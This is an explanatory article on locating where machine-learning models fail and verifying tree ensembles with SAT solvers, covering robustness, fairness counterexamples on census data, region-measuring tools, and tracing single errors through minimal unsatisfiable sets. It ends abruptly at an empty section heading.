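# Locating where a model succeeds and fails, and using those regions to explain its errors

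## What it means to locate where a model succeeds or fails

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a sensor reading or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a class label or a number. Developers usually judge a model by its average error on test data, which measures how often it fails but not on which inputs. Locating success and failure means stating a condition on the inputs under which the model behaves well or badly. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, motivates this by noting that developers can infer from a low error rate that critical errors are rare, but not what form those errors will take.

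For example, an alarm might use a model that labels a machine's temperature "safe" below 50 degrees and "unsafe" otherwise. If the engineers accept "safe" only below 40, the model is wrong on every reading from 40 up to 50 and correct on all others. If 2% of readings fall in that interval, the model is 98% accurate. That figure does not show that the alarm will be late every time the machine overheats, which happens because the temperature has to pass through the 40s on its way up.

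### Regions, slices and their measures

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and produces an output $f(x)$, and the correct output is $y$. A loss, $\ell(f(x), y)$, is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate.

A region $R$ is a set of possible inputs that a stated condition picks out, here $40 \le x < 50$. It exists whether or not anyone has ever recorded a reading in it. A slice is the part of a dataset that falls in the region, and the support of the region is the number or share of data points in that slice. For $n$ labelled examples, of which $n_R$ fall in $R$, the error gap is the average loss inside the region minus the average loss overall:

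$$\text{gap}(R) = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i:\,x_i \in R} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

For the alarm, the gap is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A model that made the same number of mistakes at random temperatures would also be 98% accurate, but its gap for the same interval would be about zero. An error slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than average.

Support and error gap both depend on the data as well as the model. If a hot summer puts 20% of readings between 40 and 50, accuracy drops to 80% and the gap to 0.80, even though the model and its failing region have not changed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, a law-review article on explanations of automated decisions, Edwards and Veale (2017) note more generally that a system with 90% accuracy on test data will usually do worse in use, because the world changes.

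Support also limits what a test can find. A test set of 50 independently drawn readings has a 36% chance of containing none between 40 and 50, in which case a developer would measure perfect accuracy. With 200 readings, the chance is below 2%. The error gap of an empty slice is undefined, because there are no errors to average. Gisolfi therefore holds that statistical techniques give no insight into a region without data, whereas a formal proof works from the model's structure and needs no data.

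Two further measures describe how well a reported region fits some behaviour of the model. Purity is the share of the region on which the model shows that behaviour. Coverage is the share of all inputs with the behaviour that the reported regions contain. Suppose that readings are spread evenly between 35 and 50 degrees, and that the model's output is wrong from 40 degrees up. As a report of failures, "35 to 50" has full coverage but a purity of only two thirds. "45 to 50" is pure but covers only half of the failures, so an operator who ignores the alarm only in that range will still trust it wrongly at 42 degrees. The behaviour can also be a success, as in the region "below 40", where the outputs are always correct.

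A region's purity over data points can differ from its purity over all possible inputs. Gisolfi searched datasets for boxes, each defined by ranges on two attributes, that met minimum levels of support and purity, then used a solver to check whether a trained model returned one class everywhere inside. In one box from an image dataset with 19 attributes, the model did so except in two small areas, which the solver listed. Such areas often contain no recorded data, in which case the purity calculated from the data would be 100% even though the model doesn't return the same class throughout the box.

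A condition can have perfect purity and perfect coverage and still be useless. "Inputs on which the model is wrong" is an example, because nobody can apply it without already knowing the right answers. Gisolfi similarly notes that the model itself always counts as a description of what it does, but an uninteresting one. A useful condition has to be short enough to read, and people must be able to check it before they know the correct output.

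### Wrong by the label or wrong by the requirement

In the alarm example, the engineers' requirement supplied the correct answers. Suppose they instead come from an inspector who examines the machine after each reading and records whether it was in danger. At 45 degrees she may find nothing wrong and write "safe", so the model's output matches her label but breaks the requirement. At 30 degrees she may find a cracked bearing and write "unsafe", so the model's output is a misclassification even though it meets the requirement. The model can therefore fail in different regions under the two standards, and neither region has to contain the other.

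A specification is a requirement on a model's outputs for given inputs, stated precisely enough to check. A counterexample is an input on which the model violates the specification, or a pair of inputs when the specification requires consistency. For example, if two loan applicants who differ only in race must receive the same decision, a pair who receive different decisions is a counterexample, even if we don't know which decision was correct.

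Gisolfi's critical errors are faults that a human decision-maker would not show, such as an output that flips under an imperceptible change to the input, very different treatment of similar individuals, or an error on an easy case. He leaves out plain misclassification because, he argues, people get hard borderline cases wrong too and a model should be allowed the same mistakes. He would rather have a lender's model make some wrong credit decisions than treat otherwise identical applicants differently by race. In intensive care, he would accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous decline that a simple safety rule would have caught.

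This ordering is reasonable for those settings, but a specification covers only the requirements someone thought to write down. An alarm that returned "unsafe" for every reading would satisfy the 40-degree requirement but be useless. Comparing its outputs with the inspector's labels would reveal this, and might also reveal problems that no engineer had foreseen, such as the bearing at 30 degrees. But labels exist only for inputs that someone has examined, and they include the examiner's mistakes. Gisolfi concedes that formal verification cannot prove that a model will never make an incorrect prediction. It can prove only properties that someone has stated in logic, which don't include the correct answer for an input nobody has examined.

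### "Subspace" and "model-centric"

Many authors call regions of inputs "subspaces". *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way in the name of its method, Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations (MUSE). MUSE describes a model with nested if-then rules. An outer rule defines a region of the input space, and the inner rules describe the model's behaviour there. For the alarm, an outer rule might be "if the temperature is between 40 and 50", with the inner rule "then the output is safe".

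MUSE selects rules that are easy to read and that reproduce the model's outputs. Neither criterion uses the correct answers, so the rules describe what the model does in a region, and someone still has to compare that with labels or a specification. *How do I fool you?* (2019) adds constraints to MUSE so that its explanations closely match the model's outputs while leaving out chosen features, including ones that a user would object to. A rule can therefore predict the outputs in a region well but give the wrong reasons for them. *Incremental XAI* (2024) criticizes this family of methods for giving each region its own explanation, which leaves users to remember them all and work out how they relate.

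In work on failing regions, a "subspace" is a set of inputs and need not be linear. In linear algebra, a subspace must contain the sum of any two of its members, so the interval from 40 to 50 is not one, since 45 plus 45 is 90. The literature on neural networks uses both senses. *ELUDE* (2022), for example, looks for a small set of directions in a network's feature representation, the lists of numbers that the network computes from its inputs, and examines which images activate each direction. Those directions span a linear subspace.

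The term "model-centric" causes more trouble. *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) applies it to explanations that a solver derives from a logical encoding of the trained model, and contrasts these with the "data-centric" explanations of two popular tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input and reports each feature's weight. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a single prediction among the input features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

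The alarm's only input is temperature, so for a reading of 45 degrees SHAP would attribute the whole difference from the average output to temperature. LIME's result would depend on the width of the neighbourhood the user chose. If the neighbourhood is narrow, every output in it is "safe" and temperature gets a weight of zero. If it is wide enough to cross 50 degrees, temperature gets a substantial weight. Morales and colleagues object that nobody knows the correct neighbourhood. Neither tool would return the interval from 40 to 50, because neither takes the requirement as an input. A solver given both the model's rule and the requirement can derive the interval exactly.

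That argument is about fitness for a particular purpose, but Morales and colleagues go further and conclude that LIME and SHAP are too brittle for safety-critical use. Their comparison covers one breast-cancer dataset and random forests of ten decision trees, and they leave other datasets and studies with human users to future work. Knowing which features influenced a prediction can still help a clinician check it against her own reasoning.

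The Carnegie Mellon group has not used the terms consistently either. Gisolfi, who co-authored the 2021 paper, names SHAP as a notable model-centric method in his thesis a year later and lists LIME as both model-centric and data-centric. The same passage gives a criterion that settles most cases. An explanation of a trained model is data-centric if it appeals to the data used to train or evaluate the model. A model-centric explanation, in this strict sense, derives from the trained model's own structure rather than its scores on a sample.

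Edwards and Veale had made a different distinction in 2017, when they examined what European data-protection law might require a company to tell people about automated decisions. For them, a model-centric explanation gives broad information about a model that does not depend on any one decision, such as its purpose, training data, or accuracy on important subcategories of data. A "subject-centric" explanation starts from one person's record. An applicant might learn from it what would have changed the decision, or whether the model misclassifies people like her more often than average.

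The two vocabularies use "model-centric" differently. A table of error rates by age group is model-centric for the lawyers and data-centric for the engineers. A solver's finding that one patient's diagnosis would flip if a single measurement rose slightly is model-centric for the engineers and subject-centric for the lawyers. LIME, which Edwards and Veale cite as a source of subject-centric explanations, is not model-centric in either paper.

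### Three questions about a failure

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a presentation on the programme of that name at the American defence research agency DARPA, lists six questions that users ask an AI system. They include "When do you fail?", "Why did you do that?" and "How do I correct an error?" Applied to a failure, these become separate questions about when the model fails, what in the model produces the failure, and what change would remove it.

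The alarm fails from 40 up to 50 degrees. Its threshold of 50 causes the failure, and lowering the threshold to 40 removes it. Only the temperature range is a region, and neither the cause nor the fix follows from it, though the three are so closely related here that they look like a single answer.

A second alarm consists of three small decision trees that vote. One tree votes "safe" below 35 degrees, another below 50 and another below 60, and the majority decides. At least two trees vote "safe" exactly when the temperature is below 50, so this alarm gives the same output as the original on every possible reading and has the same failing region. The failure now comes from the trees with thresholds of 50 and 60, which together outvote the tree with a threshold of 35. The repair is no longer unique, since lowering either the 50 or the 60 threshold to 40 is enough. Neither testing from outside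 nor a perfect map of where the alarms fail could tell them apart.

We can't tell from the region alone how training produced the fault. The training set may have had no readings between 40 and 50, in which case a threshold anywhere in that gap would have fitted the data equally well. Or someone may have mislabelled the readings in that range. An engineer would collect new data in the first case and correct the old labels in the second.

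Removing a failure also means leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In the alarm with a single threshold, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 affects only readings in the failing region. In a model with many inputs, one threshold usually affects many cases, so moving it can create new errors far from the one being fixed. For this reason, in experiments on correcting single misclassifications, Gisolfi accepted a change to a model only if its accuracy on data it had already seen did not fall. He notes that under this rule the repaired model may still get different examples wrong, as long as it makes no more errors than before.

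## Proving where a tree ensemble breaks a requirement

A decision tree passes an input through a series of threshold tests. Each test compares one attribute with a number (for example, "is the temperature below 50?"), and the answer determines which test comes next. The last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. In a voting ensemble, each tree votes for a class, and the model outputs the class with the most votes. Random forests usually work this way. In gradient-boosted trees, the other common kind of ensemble, each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the trees' outputs.

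The tests on the path to a leaf limit each attribute to a range, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box, which is an interval for one attribute and a rectangle for two. Overlaying the boxes from all the trees divides the input space into smaller boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant inside each. If a requirement on the output also consists of threshold conditions, the region where the model breaks it is a finite collection of boxes.

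There may be far too many boxes for a program to check each one. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so 25 such trees have up to 4 × 10³⁷ combinations of leaves, though no input can reach most of them because their ranges contradict each other. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that checks the robustness of a single tree in time proportional to its size. For ensembles the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case.

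### The ensemble as a logical formula

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT solvers are programs that search for such an assignment. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule excluding that combination, which often eliminates a large part of the search.

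Gisolfi's software, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA), translates a trained voting ensemble into a formula and adds the statement that the model breaks the specification. An assignment of values that makes both true describes a counterexample. For example, the three trees in the previous section's alarm vote "safe" below 35, 50 and 60 degrees, but the engineers accept "safe" only below 40.

The formula has one variable per threshold. $T_{35}$ is true when the temperature is below 35, and $T_{50}$ and $T_{60}$ work the same way. The requirement adds $T_{40}$. A temperature below 35 is also below 40, so the formula needs ordering rules:

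$$(T_{35} \Rightarrow T_{40}) \land (T_{40} \Rightarrow T_{50}) \land (T_{50} \Rightarrow T_{60})$$

Without these rules, the solver could choose a temperature that is below 35 but not below 60. The rules reduce the 16 possible assignments to five, one for each interval the thresholds create.

Other variables record which nodes of each tree are active. The root is always active. A left child is active exactly when its parent is active and the parent's test is true, and a right child exactly when its parent is active and the parent's test is false. The active leaf determines the tree's vote. In the alarm, each tree has a single test, so $P_1$, which is true when tree 1 votes "safe", has the same value as $T_{35}$. Likewise, $P_2$ equals $T_{50}$ and $P_3$ equals $T_{60}$.

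SAT has no arithmetic, so the formula has to count votes by logic alone. Let $S_{j,m}$ be true when at least $j$ of the first $m$ trees vote "safe". Then

$$S_{j,m} \iff (P_m \land S_{j-1,m-1}) \lor S_{j,m-1}$$

That is, there are at least $j$ "safe" votes after tree $m$ if there were already $j$ before it, or if there were $j-1$ and tree $m$ adds one. With three trees, the output is "safe" when $S_{2,3}$ is true. With more than two classes, the winning class may have less than half of the votes, so Gisolfi keeps a counter for each class and adds rules that compare the counters.

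The alarm breaks its requirement when $T_{40}$ is false and $S_{2,3}$ is true. If $T_{40}$ is false, the ordering rules make $T_{35}$ false too, so tree 1 votes "unsafe". For $S_{2,3}$ to be true, both other trees must then vote "safe", which makes $T_{50}$ and $T_{60}$ true. The solver's assignment therefore means that the reading is at least 40 and below 50, and every reading in that range is a counterexample.

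| Temperature | Votes for "safe" | Output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 35 | 3 | safe | met |
| 35 to 40 | 2 | safe | met |
| 40 to 50 | 2 | safe | broken |
| 50 to 60 | 1 | unsafe | met |
| 60 or above | 0 | unsafe | met |

Now suppose an engineer lowers the second tree's threshold to 40. If $T_{40}$ is false, the first two trees vote "unsafe", and the third can't supply a majority alone. No assignment works, so the solver returns a proof that no temperature breaks the requirement. Counterexamples and proofs are both certificates, meaning that someone can check them independently. They can run the model on a counterexample or use a second program to verify each step of a proof.

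One counterexample may cover only a small part of the failing region. To find the rest, Gisolfi adds a rule that forbids the combination of leaves just found and solves again. He repeats this until the solver proves that no other counterexamples exist. For the original alarm, this takes one counterexample and one proof. A larger model can have so many violating boxes that the process never finishes in practice.

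*On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) described how to write each tree as a Boolean function, combine the trees with a majority gate and pass the result to a SAT solver. TEA came later, though Gisolfi presents it as the first SAT encoding of a voting tree ensemble. His more distinctive contributions are the vote counter and the size of the experiments. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes several earlier verifiers that used solvers for arithmetic as well as logic. These solvers are often slower, but unlike a vote counter, they can add up the real-valued leaves of boosted trees.

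### Three kinds of specification

A model is locally robust at a known input $x$ if it gives the same class to $x$ and to every input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than $\delta_i$ in each attribute $i$. With a margin of 5 degrees, the alarm's output at 48 is not robust, because it changes at 50. The output at 44 is robust, because every reading from 39 to 49 gives "safe", but it is wrong by the engineers' requirement. Local robustness therefore shows only that the output is stable near a point.

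Global robustness covers every pair of similar inputs, whether or not anyone has recorded them. Requiring the same class for every such pair would be too strict: unless a model always gives the same answer, its output changes somewhere, and for a continuous attribute two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Gisolfi instead limits how far the vote can move. If $v(x)$ lists the share of trees voting for each class, the specification is

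$$|x_i - x'_i| < \delta_i \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; \max_c |v_c(x) - v_c(x')| < \varepsilon$$

To check this requirement, TEA puts two copies of the ensemble into one formula, keeps their inputs within $\delta$ of each other, and requires their vote counts to differ by at least $\varepsilon$. In the alarm example, readings less than 5 degrees apart get vote counts that differ by at most one. Within a margin of 12 degrees, the readings 49 and 60 get vote counts that differ by two.

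A safety constraint defines a region and the acceptable outputs there, like the alarm's rule that the output must be "unsafe" at 40 degrees or above. Only this kind of specification depends on what the right answer is, so someone who knows the domain has to supply it. Gisolfi tested such constraints on clinical models, where tuning the voting threshold could satisfy them, and on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

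### Speed and results on robustness

Gisolfi compared TEA with VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), the subject of *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019). According to his account, VoTE enumerates the boxes of an ensemble and groups them before testing, whereas a SAT solver can discard many of them without looking. Both groups trained random forests to predict whether two simulated vehicles would collide, using six attributes scaled from 0 to 1. They then checked local robustness at 3,000 test points with a margin of 0.05. The total times, in seconds, were:

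| Maximum depth | Trees | TEA | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 53 | 56 |
| 10 | 25 | 133 | 286 |
| 15 | 20 | 502 | 273 |
| 15 | 25 | 1,145 | 1,651 |
| 20 | 20 | 965 | 367 |
| 20 | 25 | 1,950 | 2,520 |

TEA was slower than VoTE on the two deeper forests of 20 trees and faster on all three forests of 25 trees, which is weak evidence that TEA scales better. Gisolfi took VoTE's times from the earlier paper instead of rerunning VoTE, and he trained his own forests with the same settings, so differences in hardware and models could explain some of the gaps.

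The tools differed more clearly in what they could check on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels. The VoTE experiments covered only changes within a window of 5 by 5 pixels, while TEA let all 784 pixels vary by one brightness level out of 255. Checking 10,500 images on TEA's largest forest, which had 25 trees of depth 20, took 141,558 seconds of processor time, or about 13 seconds per image. That forest was 96% accurate but robust on only 33% of the images. On the rest, a change too small to see could alter the predicted digit.

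Global robustness was harder to prove and rarely held. On the vehicle data, the forests satisfied it only for very small input changes and loose limits on how much the vote could change, and one proof took nearly two weeks. On MNIST, only forests of depth 5 satisfied it, and only when the limit was so loose that it ruled out only a change from every vote for a digit to none.

Gisolfi's test of six models that screen vehicles for radioactive material at US ports of entry shows why these regions matter even when errors are rare. All six were between 98.6% and 98.7% accurate on test data. The physicists wanted to be sure that a dangerous load would not pass as safe because it was in a different vehicle. For each of more than 100,000 test points, Gisolfi checked whether changing about ten vehicle attributes by up to three standard deviations could alter the output. Three models met the requirement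 at every point, and the other three failed at between 0.002% and 0.044% of points. In one case, the model would have passed a dangerous load as safe if the vehicle had been slightly smaller and its payload slightly lighter. The failing box was 5.6 units wide on an attribute that the search could change by 432 in either direction, so random sampling would probably have missed it.

Gisolfi concludes that the three passing models will never downgrade a load because of its vehicle. The proofs establish this only for loads that match one of the test points in every attribute except vehicle, and a new load might match none of them.

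He also tested whether robustness could separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. For one of the screening models, set to a false-positive rate of 1%, he allowed each attribute to change by up to 69% of its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Of the correct positive predictions, 84% were robust to these changes, compared with 6% of the false ones. For another model, set to a false-positive rate of 0.05%, robustness hardly distinguished the two groups. Low robustness can therefore be a useful warning of error in some models, but not a dependable one in general.

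### Mapping unfair treatment

Global robustness becomes a fairness test when the two inputs must match in everything except protected attributes such as race or sex. Gisolfi trained ten random forests on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each had ten trees of depth 5, and the forests differed only in their random seed. For each forest, he found the strictest limit on vote changes that the solver could prove.

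When only sex could vary, the limit ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the ten forests. When only marital status could vary, in three forests all ten trees changed their votes for some pair of otherwise identical people. One of those three forests was the most accurate of the ten, at 83.8%. The least accurate, at 81.2%, satisfied stricter limits on several attributes, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer it.

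For one forest, Gisolfi then enumerated every counterexample in which race, sex or both could vary and at least six of the ten votes changed. A swing of six votes in ten always reverses the majority, so each counterexample is a pair of boxes in which otherwise identical people receive different predictions. In 8,582 of them, a white man received the higher-income prediction and a Black woman did not, while the reverse was true in only 49. Between Black men and white women, the men received the higher-income prediction in 1,337 cases and the women in 106. Overall, the predictions favoured men of every recorded race over women and, to a lesser extent, disadvantaged Black people within each sex.

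This is a complete map of the forest's violations of that specification, which no sample of test cases could provide. But the counts are of combinations of leaves, not people. A finely divided part of the input space can contribute thousands of counterexamples and contain no applicants, while a single large box might contain a tenth of all applicants. The direction of the bias is informative, but the ratio of 8,582 to 49 does not measure how much more often real Black women are disadvantaged.

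### Box rules with exceptions

A candidate specification can also come from the data. The two-attribute boxes that Gisolfi mined from datasets provide short rules such as "inside this box the model always predicts blue". To test such a rule, TEA restricts the input to the box and searches for a counterexample, which is an input that the model assigns to any other class. If none exists, the rule is proved for every input in the box. Otherwise, enumerating the counterexamples gives the exceptions to the rule.

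In the Statlog image example from the previous section, the rule has two exceptions, and with them it describes the model exactly throughout the box. Whether people can use such a rule depends on how many exceptions it needs. Two are easy to read, but a box with hundreds of thin regions that are exceptions would be no easier to understand than the trees.

An exception is a place where the model departs from a pattern in the data, and the departure may be correct. A box that is 95% blue in the data also contains some inputs of other classes, so the model can be right to predict another class there. We need labels or a safety constraint to tell which exceptions are failures.

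### Violations where there are no data

The solver treats every combination of attribute values as possible. In the fairness test, changing sex alone can produce a woman whose role is "husband", because the census data also record family role. Gisolfi notes that such implausible inputs can make an otherwise acceptable model fail.

Gisolfi's remedy is to draw a box around each training point and restrict the search to the union of these boxes. The user sets the size of the boxes by judgement or from the spread of each attribute. Rewriting the formula with extra variables keeps its length proportional to the number of points. Gisolfi describes the restriction as a logical stand-in for the usual assumption that future data will resemble past data.

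A search that relies on that assumption can miss the failures that a proof is best suited to find. Suppose the alarm's training data contain no readings between 38 and 52 degrees, and the engineers search within 2 degrees of each point. The boxes around the readings at 38 and 52 cover 36 to 40 and 50 to 54. The solver would certify the original alarm as safe, because the entire failing interval from 40 to 50 lies between those boxes. The lack of readings there may be why training put the threshold in the wrong place.

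The restriction can also leave in some implausible inputs, because each attribute varies independently within a box. A box around a tall, heavy person may include a tall person at a weight nobody of that height has. Gisolfi also suggests that users can shorten the list of boxes by removing data points where the model violates the specification. This is reasonable when a point is a recording error, but otherwise the user certifies the model by deleting evidence that it violates the specification. It is safer to run both searches and report violations near the data separately from distant ones, so that a domain expert can judge which of the distant ones could occur.

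### From one counterexample to a measured region

Scale still limits all of these methods. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size and ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. Boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests, as earlier work on VoTE had also found, though differences in depth and number of trees may partly explain this. Some tools give bounds when an exact answer would take too long. With Veritas, the verifier in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the gap between the bounds was wider for larger and deeper ensembles.

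*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) introduced BoxQTE, which bounds the size of the violating region. It looks for pairs of boxes where similar people receive different classes, and computes the violating part of each box from its overlap with the other. It counts a violation only if the model's confidence in the first output exceeds a chosen level, which removes many of the unavoidable pairs near a decision boundary. After finding each pair, it excludes that pair from the search, along with any box whose violations the pair already covers.

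BoxQTE can stop at any time and still give a guarantee. Let $N$ be the volume of input space not yet known to be low-confidence, $C$ the confident part that it has fully checked, and $U$ the unfair volume found there. The unfair share of confident inputs then lies between

$$\frac{U}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{U + (N - C)}{N}$$

With $N = 80$, $C = 60$ and $U = 6$, the unfair share lies between 7.5% and 32.5%. The upper figure assumes everything unchecked is unfair, so the program checks the largest boxes first to narrow the range quickly. Zhao and colleagues tested the program on boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, and report that it outperformed a method that repeatedly splits the input space, which was adapted from neural networks.

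*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts boxes instead of measuring volume. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the paper's software, XCount, counts every box from which a small change in a sensitive attribute can move the output by more than a set limit. In the paper's smallest example, two trees with two thresholds on each of two attributes create nine boxes. The trees' outputs add up to 70 in one box and −15 in another, which is one threshold away on the sensitive attribute. The difference of 85 exceeds the example's limit of 80, and these are the only two sensitive boxes.

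For larger models, XCount splits the problem by the values of the sensitive attribute and uses random sampling to avoid counting the same box twice. The experiments used settings that guaranteed an estimate within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting tool. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

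Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The share of boxes that are sensitive doesn't measure this, because boxes differ in size and a threshold that never affects the output can still split one box into two. Naik and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested whether regularization, a penalty on complexity during training, reduced sensitivity. They made the counts comparable by dividing the input space for every model using the thresholds of all the models together. The number of sensitive boxes then fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy hardly changed.

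BoxQTE's volumes don't depend on how finely the trees cut the space, but they treat regions of equal volume the same, however many applicants fall in each. To estimate how many people a violation would affect, a lender would have to use data to weight each region by the number of applicants it expects there.

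## Tracing a single error to its causes in the model

A map of violating boxes shows where a tree ensemble fails, but not which of its parts produced a given wrong output. An appendix to Gisolfi's thesis treats that question as a case of the diagnostic problem, which researchers first posed for faulty circuits. The task is to find the components whose failure would explain why an observation conflicts with how a system should behave, given a description of the system.

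Gisolfi describes the trained model in logic, fixes the input, and adds the statement that the output equals the true label. The model gave a different output, so these statements contradict each other, and the solver returns a proof of the contradiction. These experiments came before TEA and used Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic.

The proof may involve many statements, so the program shortens the list by removing them one at a time and solving again after each removal. If the contradiction persists, the statement stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable set, a set of statements that contradict each other but become consistent if any one of them is removed.

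For example, the three trees in the alarm vote "safe" below 35, 50 and 60 degrees respectively. At 45 degrees the alarm returns "safe", but the engineers want "unsafe". The first tree already votes "unsafe", so the conflict involves only the reading, the rules of the other two trees and the required output. If an engineer removes either of those two rules, the alarm can return "unsafe".

The user must also decide which statements the program may remove. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the statements it may not remove "hard", and in the alarm the majority rule is one of them. Gisolfi reports the input values, thresholds and leaf labels that appear in the contradiction. He ignores changes to how the trees branch because they would make the problem much more complex.

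### Seven misclassified voting records

Gisolfi tested the method on 435 voting records from the US Congress in 1984, each covering 16 bills. He trained a forest of 20 trees to predict whether a record belonged to a Democrat or a Republican, then diagnosed each error on records he had held back from training. The thesis lists seven errors, with the number of elements that the method blamed for each:

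| Record | True party | Predicted party | Votes | Thresholds | Leaf labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Democrat | Republican | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 38 | Republican | Democrat | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | Democrat | Republican | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Democrat | Republican | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 117 | Republican | Democrat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 189 | Democrat | Republican | 7 | 30 | 11 |
| 191 | Democrat | Republican | 0 | 0 | 0 |

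The error on record 117 is the simplest to explain, because one vote accounts for it. This Republican voted against a freeze on physicians' fees, which Republicans in the data tended to support. Opposing the freeze may still be a good sign of a Democrat in most cases, so the error doesn't show that the forest learned a bad rule.

For record 189, the method traced the error to 48 elements, including leaves in 11 different trees. Gisolfi attributes this to the forest being evenly split, so that a change to any one tree would have changed the result. For record 191, the method found no single element responsible.

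### Why removing one element may not be enough

Gisolfi says that changing any element of a minimal unsatisfiable set would let the model give the correct output. This doesn't follow. Removing an element resolves the contradiction in that set, but the full description of the model may contain another contradiction that doesn't involve the element.

For example, the inspector wrote "unsafe" for the cracked bearing from the first section at 30 degrees, but all three trees vote "safe". Any two trees are a majority, so there are three minimal sets, one for each pair. If the program returns the set with the first and second trees, freeing the first tree resolves that contradiction, but the second and third trees outvote it and the alarm still returns "safe". The engineer has to change two trees. But the temperature reading belongs to all three sets, so changing it to 55 is enough to flip the output.

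*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) gives the general rule that if removing one element makes the whole formula consistent, that element belongs to every minimal unsatisfiable set. When no single removal is enough, a repair has to remove several elements together. These elements form a minimal correction set if removing all of them makes the formula consistent but removing only some of them does not.

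A small decision tree from a textbook advises playing tennis on three kinds of day: sunny with normal humidity, overcast, or rainy with weak wind. To explain why it doesn't advise playing on a sunny, humid and windy day, Gisolfi extracts a minimal set of ten statements. He writes that removing any of the ten would resolve the contradiction, but this isn't true of the statement that the third kind of day requires rain. Without that statement, the third kind of day still requires weak wind, so the tree still can't advise playing.

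The results for the voting records also don't look like complete minimal unsatisfiable sets. The table lists no elements for record 191, but the forest labels some records "Democrat", so the contradiction must depend on at least one of that member's votes, and a minimal set would have to include it. The empty list makes more sense if the table shows only elements that would correct the error on their own. Gisolfi attributes the empty list to his search, which didn't look for interactions, and suggests that changing two or more elements together might correct the error.

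*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which removing a single statement is not enough to resolve the contradictions. One contradiction involves only statement 4, and another involves statements 1, 2 and 3, so every repair must remove statement 4 and at least one of the others.

What the 11 trees listed for record 189 show depends on which kind of list the table contains. If changing any one of them would correct the error, the vote was probably 11 to 9, with a tie going to the Democrats. But an ordinary minimal set would also contain 11 trees after a vote of 15 to 5, because 11 are enough to force the output. In that case, changing just one of them would not correct the error. Some of the lists are hard to explain on either reading. For record 100, the table lists one leaf in one tree, but the trees' votes count equally.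 If relabelling that leaf changes the result, relabelling the leaf used by any other tree on the winning side must change it too.

The method can therefore trace an error to a single part only when that part belongs to every contradiction. This is easy to check by changing the part and rerunning the forest. If the output stays wrong, the minimal set still shows which elements together force the error, but it doesn't show that any one of them is responsible.

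### Inputs that split the vote

Gisolfi used the same data to ask what the forest had not learned. He looked for records on which the trees' votes split 10 to 10, since many implementations break such ties at random. He collected 500 of these records, which he calls "confusing", by excluding each one from the search after Z3 found it. The records are synthetic, so they may not match any real member of Congress.

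A tie defines a region directly, unlike a list of blamed votes, and a user can check whether a new record falls in it without knowing the member's party. To see where the region lay, Gisolfi plotted the synthetic and real records with t-SNE, a method that places similar data points near each other on a flat map. The real records formed two clusters, one for each party, and the confusing records lay between them. Almost all of the confusing records contained a vote for the freeze on physicians' fees, which was typical of Republicans, and most contained a vote for cutbacks to the synthetic fuels corporation, which was typical of Democrats. Gisolfi advises users not to trust the forest on real records that fall inside the cluster of confusing records or resemble it, and instead to retrain the model or leave the decision to a person.

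This advice is sensible for ties, but the evidence about the cluster as a whole is weaker. Each vote can be yes, no or missing, which gives about 43 million possible records. The 500 examples came from a search that tends to return similar solutions, so the votes they share may partly reflect the order in which Z3 searched. Gisolfi also suggests that some of the most isolated records, with many abstentions or absences, may be implausible.

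He argues that the confusing records are realistic because their average distance from the training records (3.03) is smaller than the average distance between training records (3.18). But the second average includes many pairs from opposite parties, so artificial points halfway between two clusters could easily have a lower average distance even if they were unrealistic.

Gisolfi doesn't report how often the forest was wrong on real records in the cluster. Some of those records may be ambiguous even to an expert, in which case more training would not help. A search for ties also misses confident errors, such as the alarm's unanimous "safe" vote for the cracked bearing.

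### The smallest change that flips a prediction

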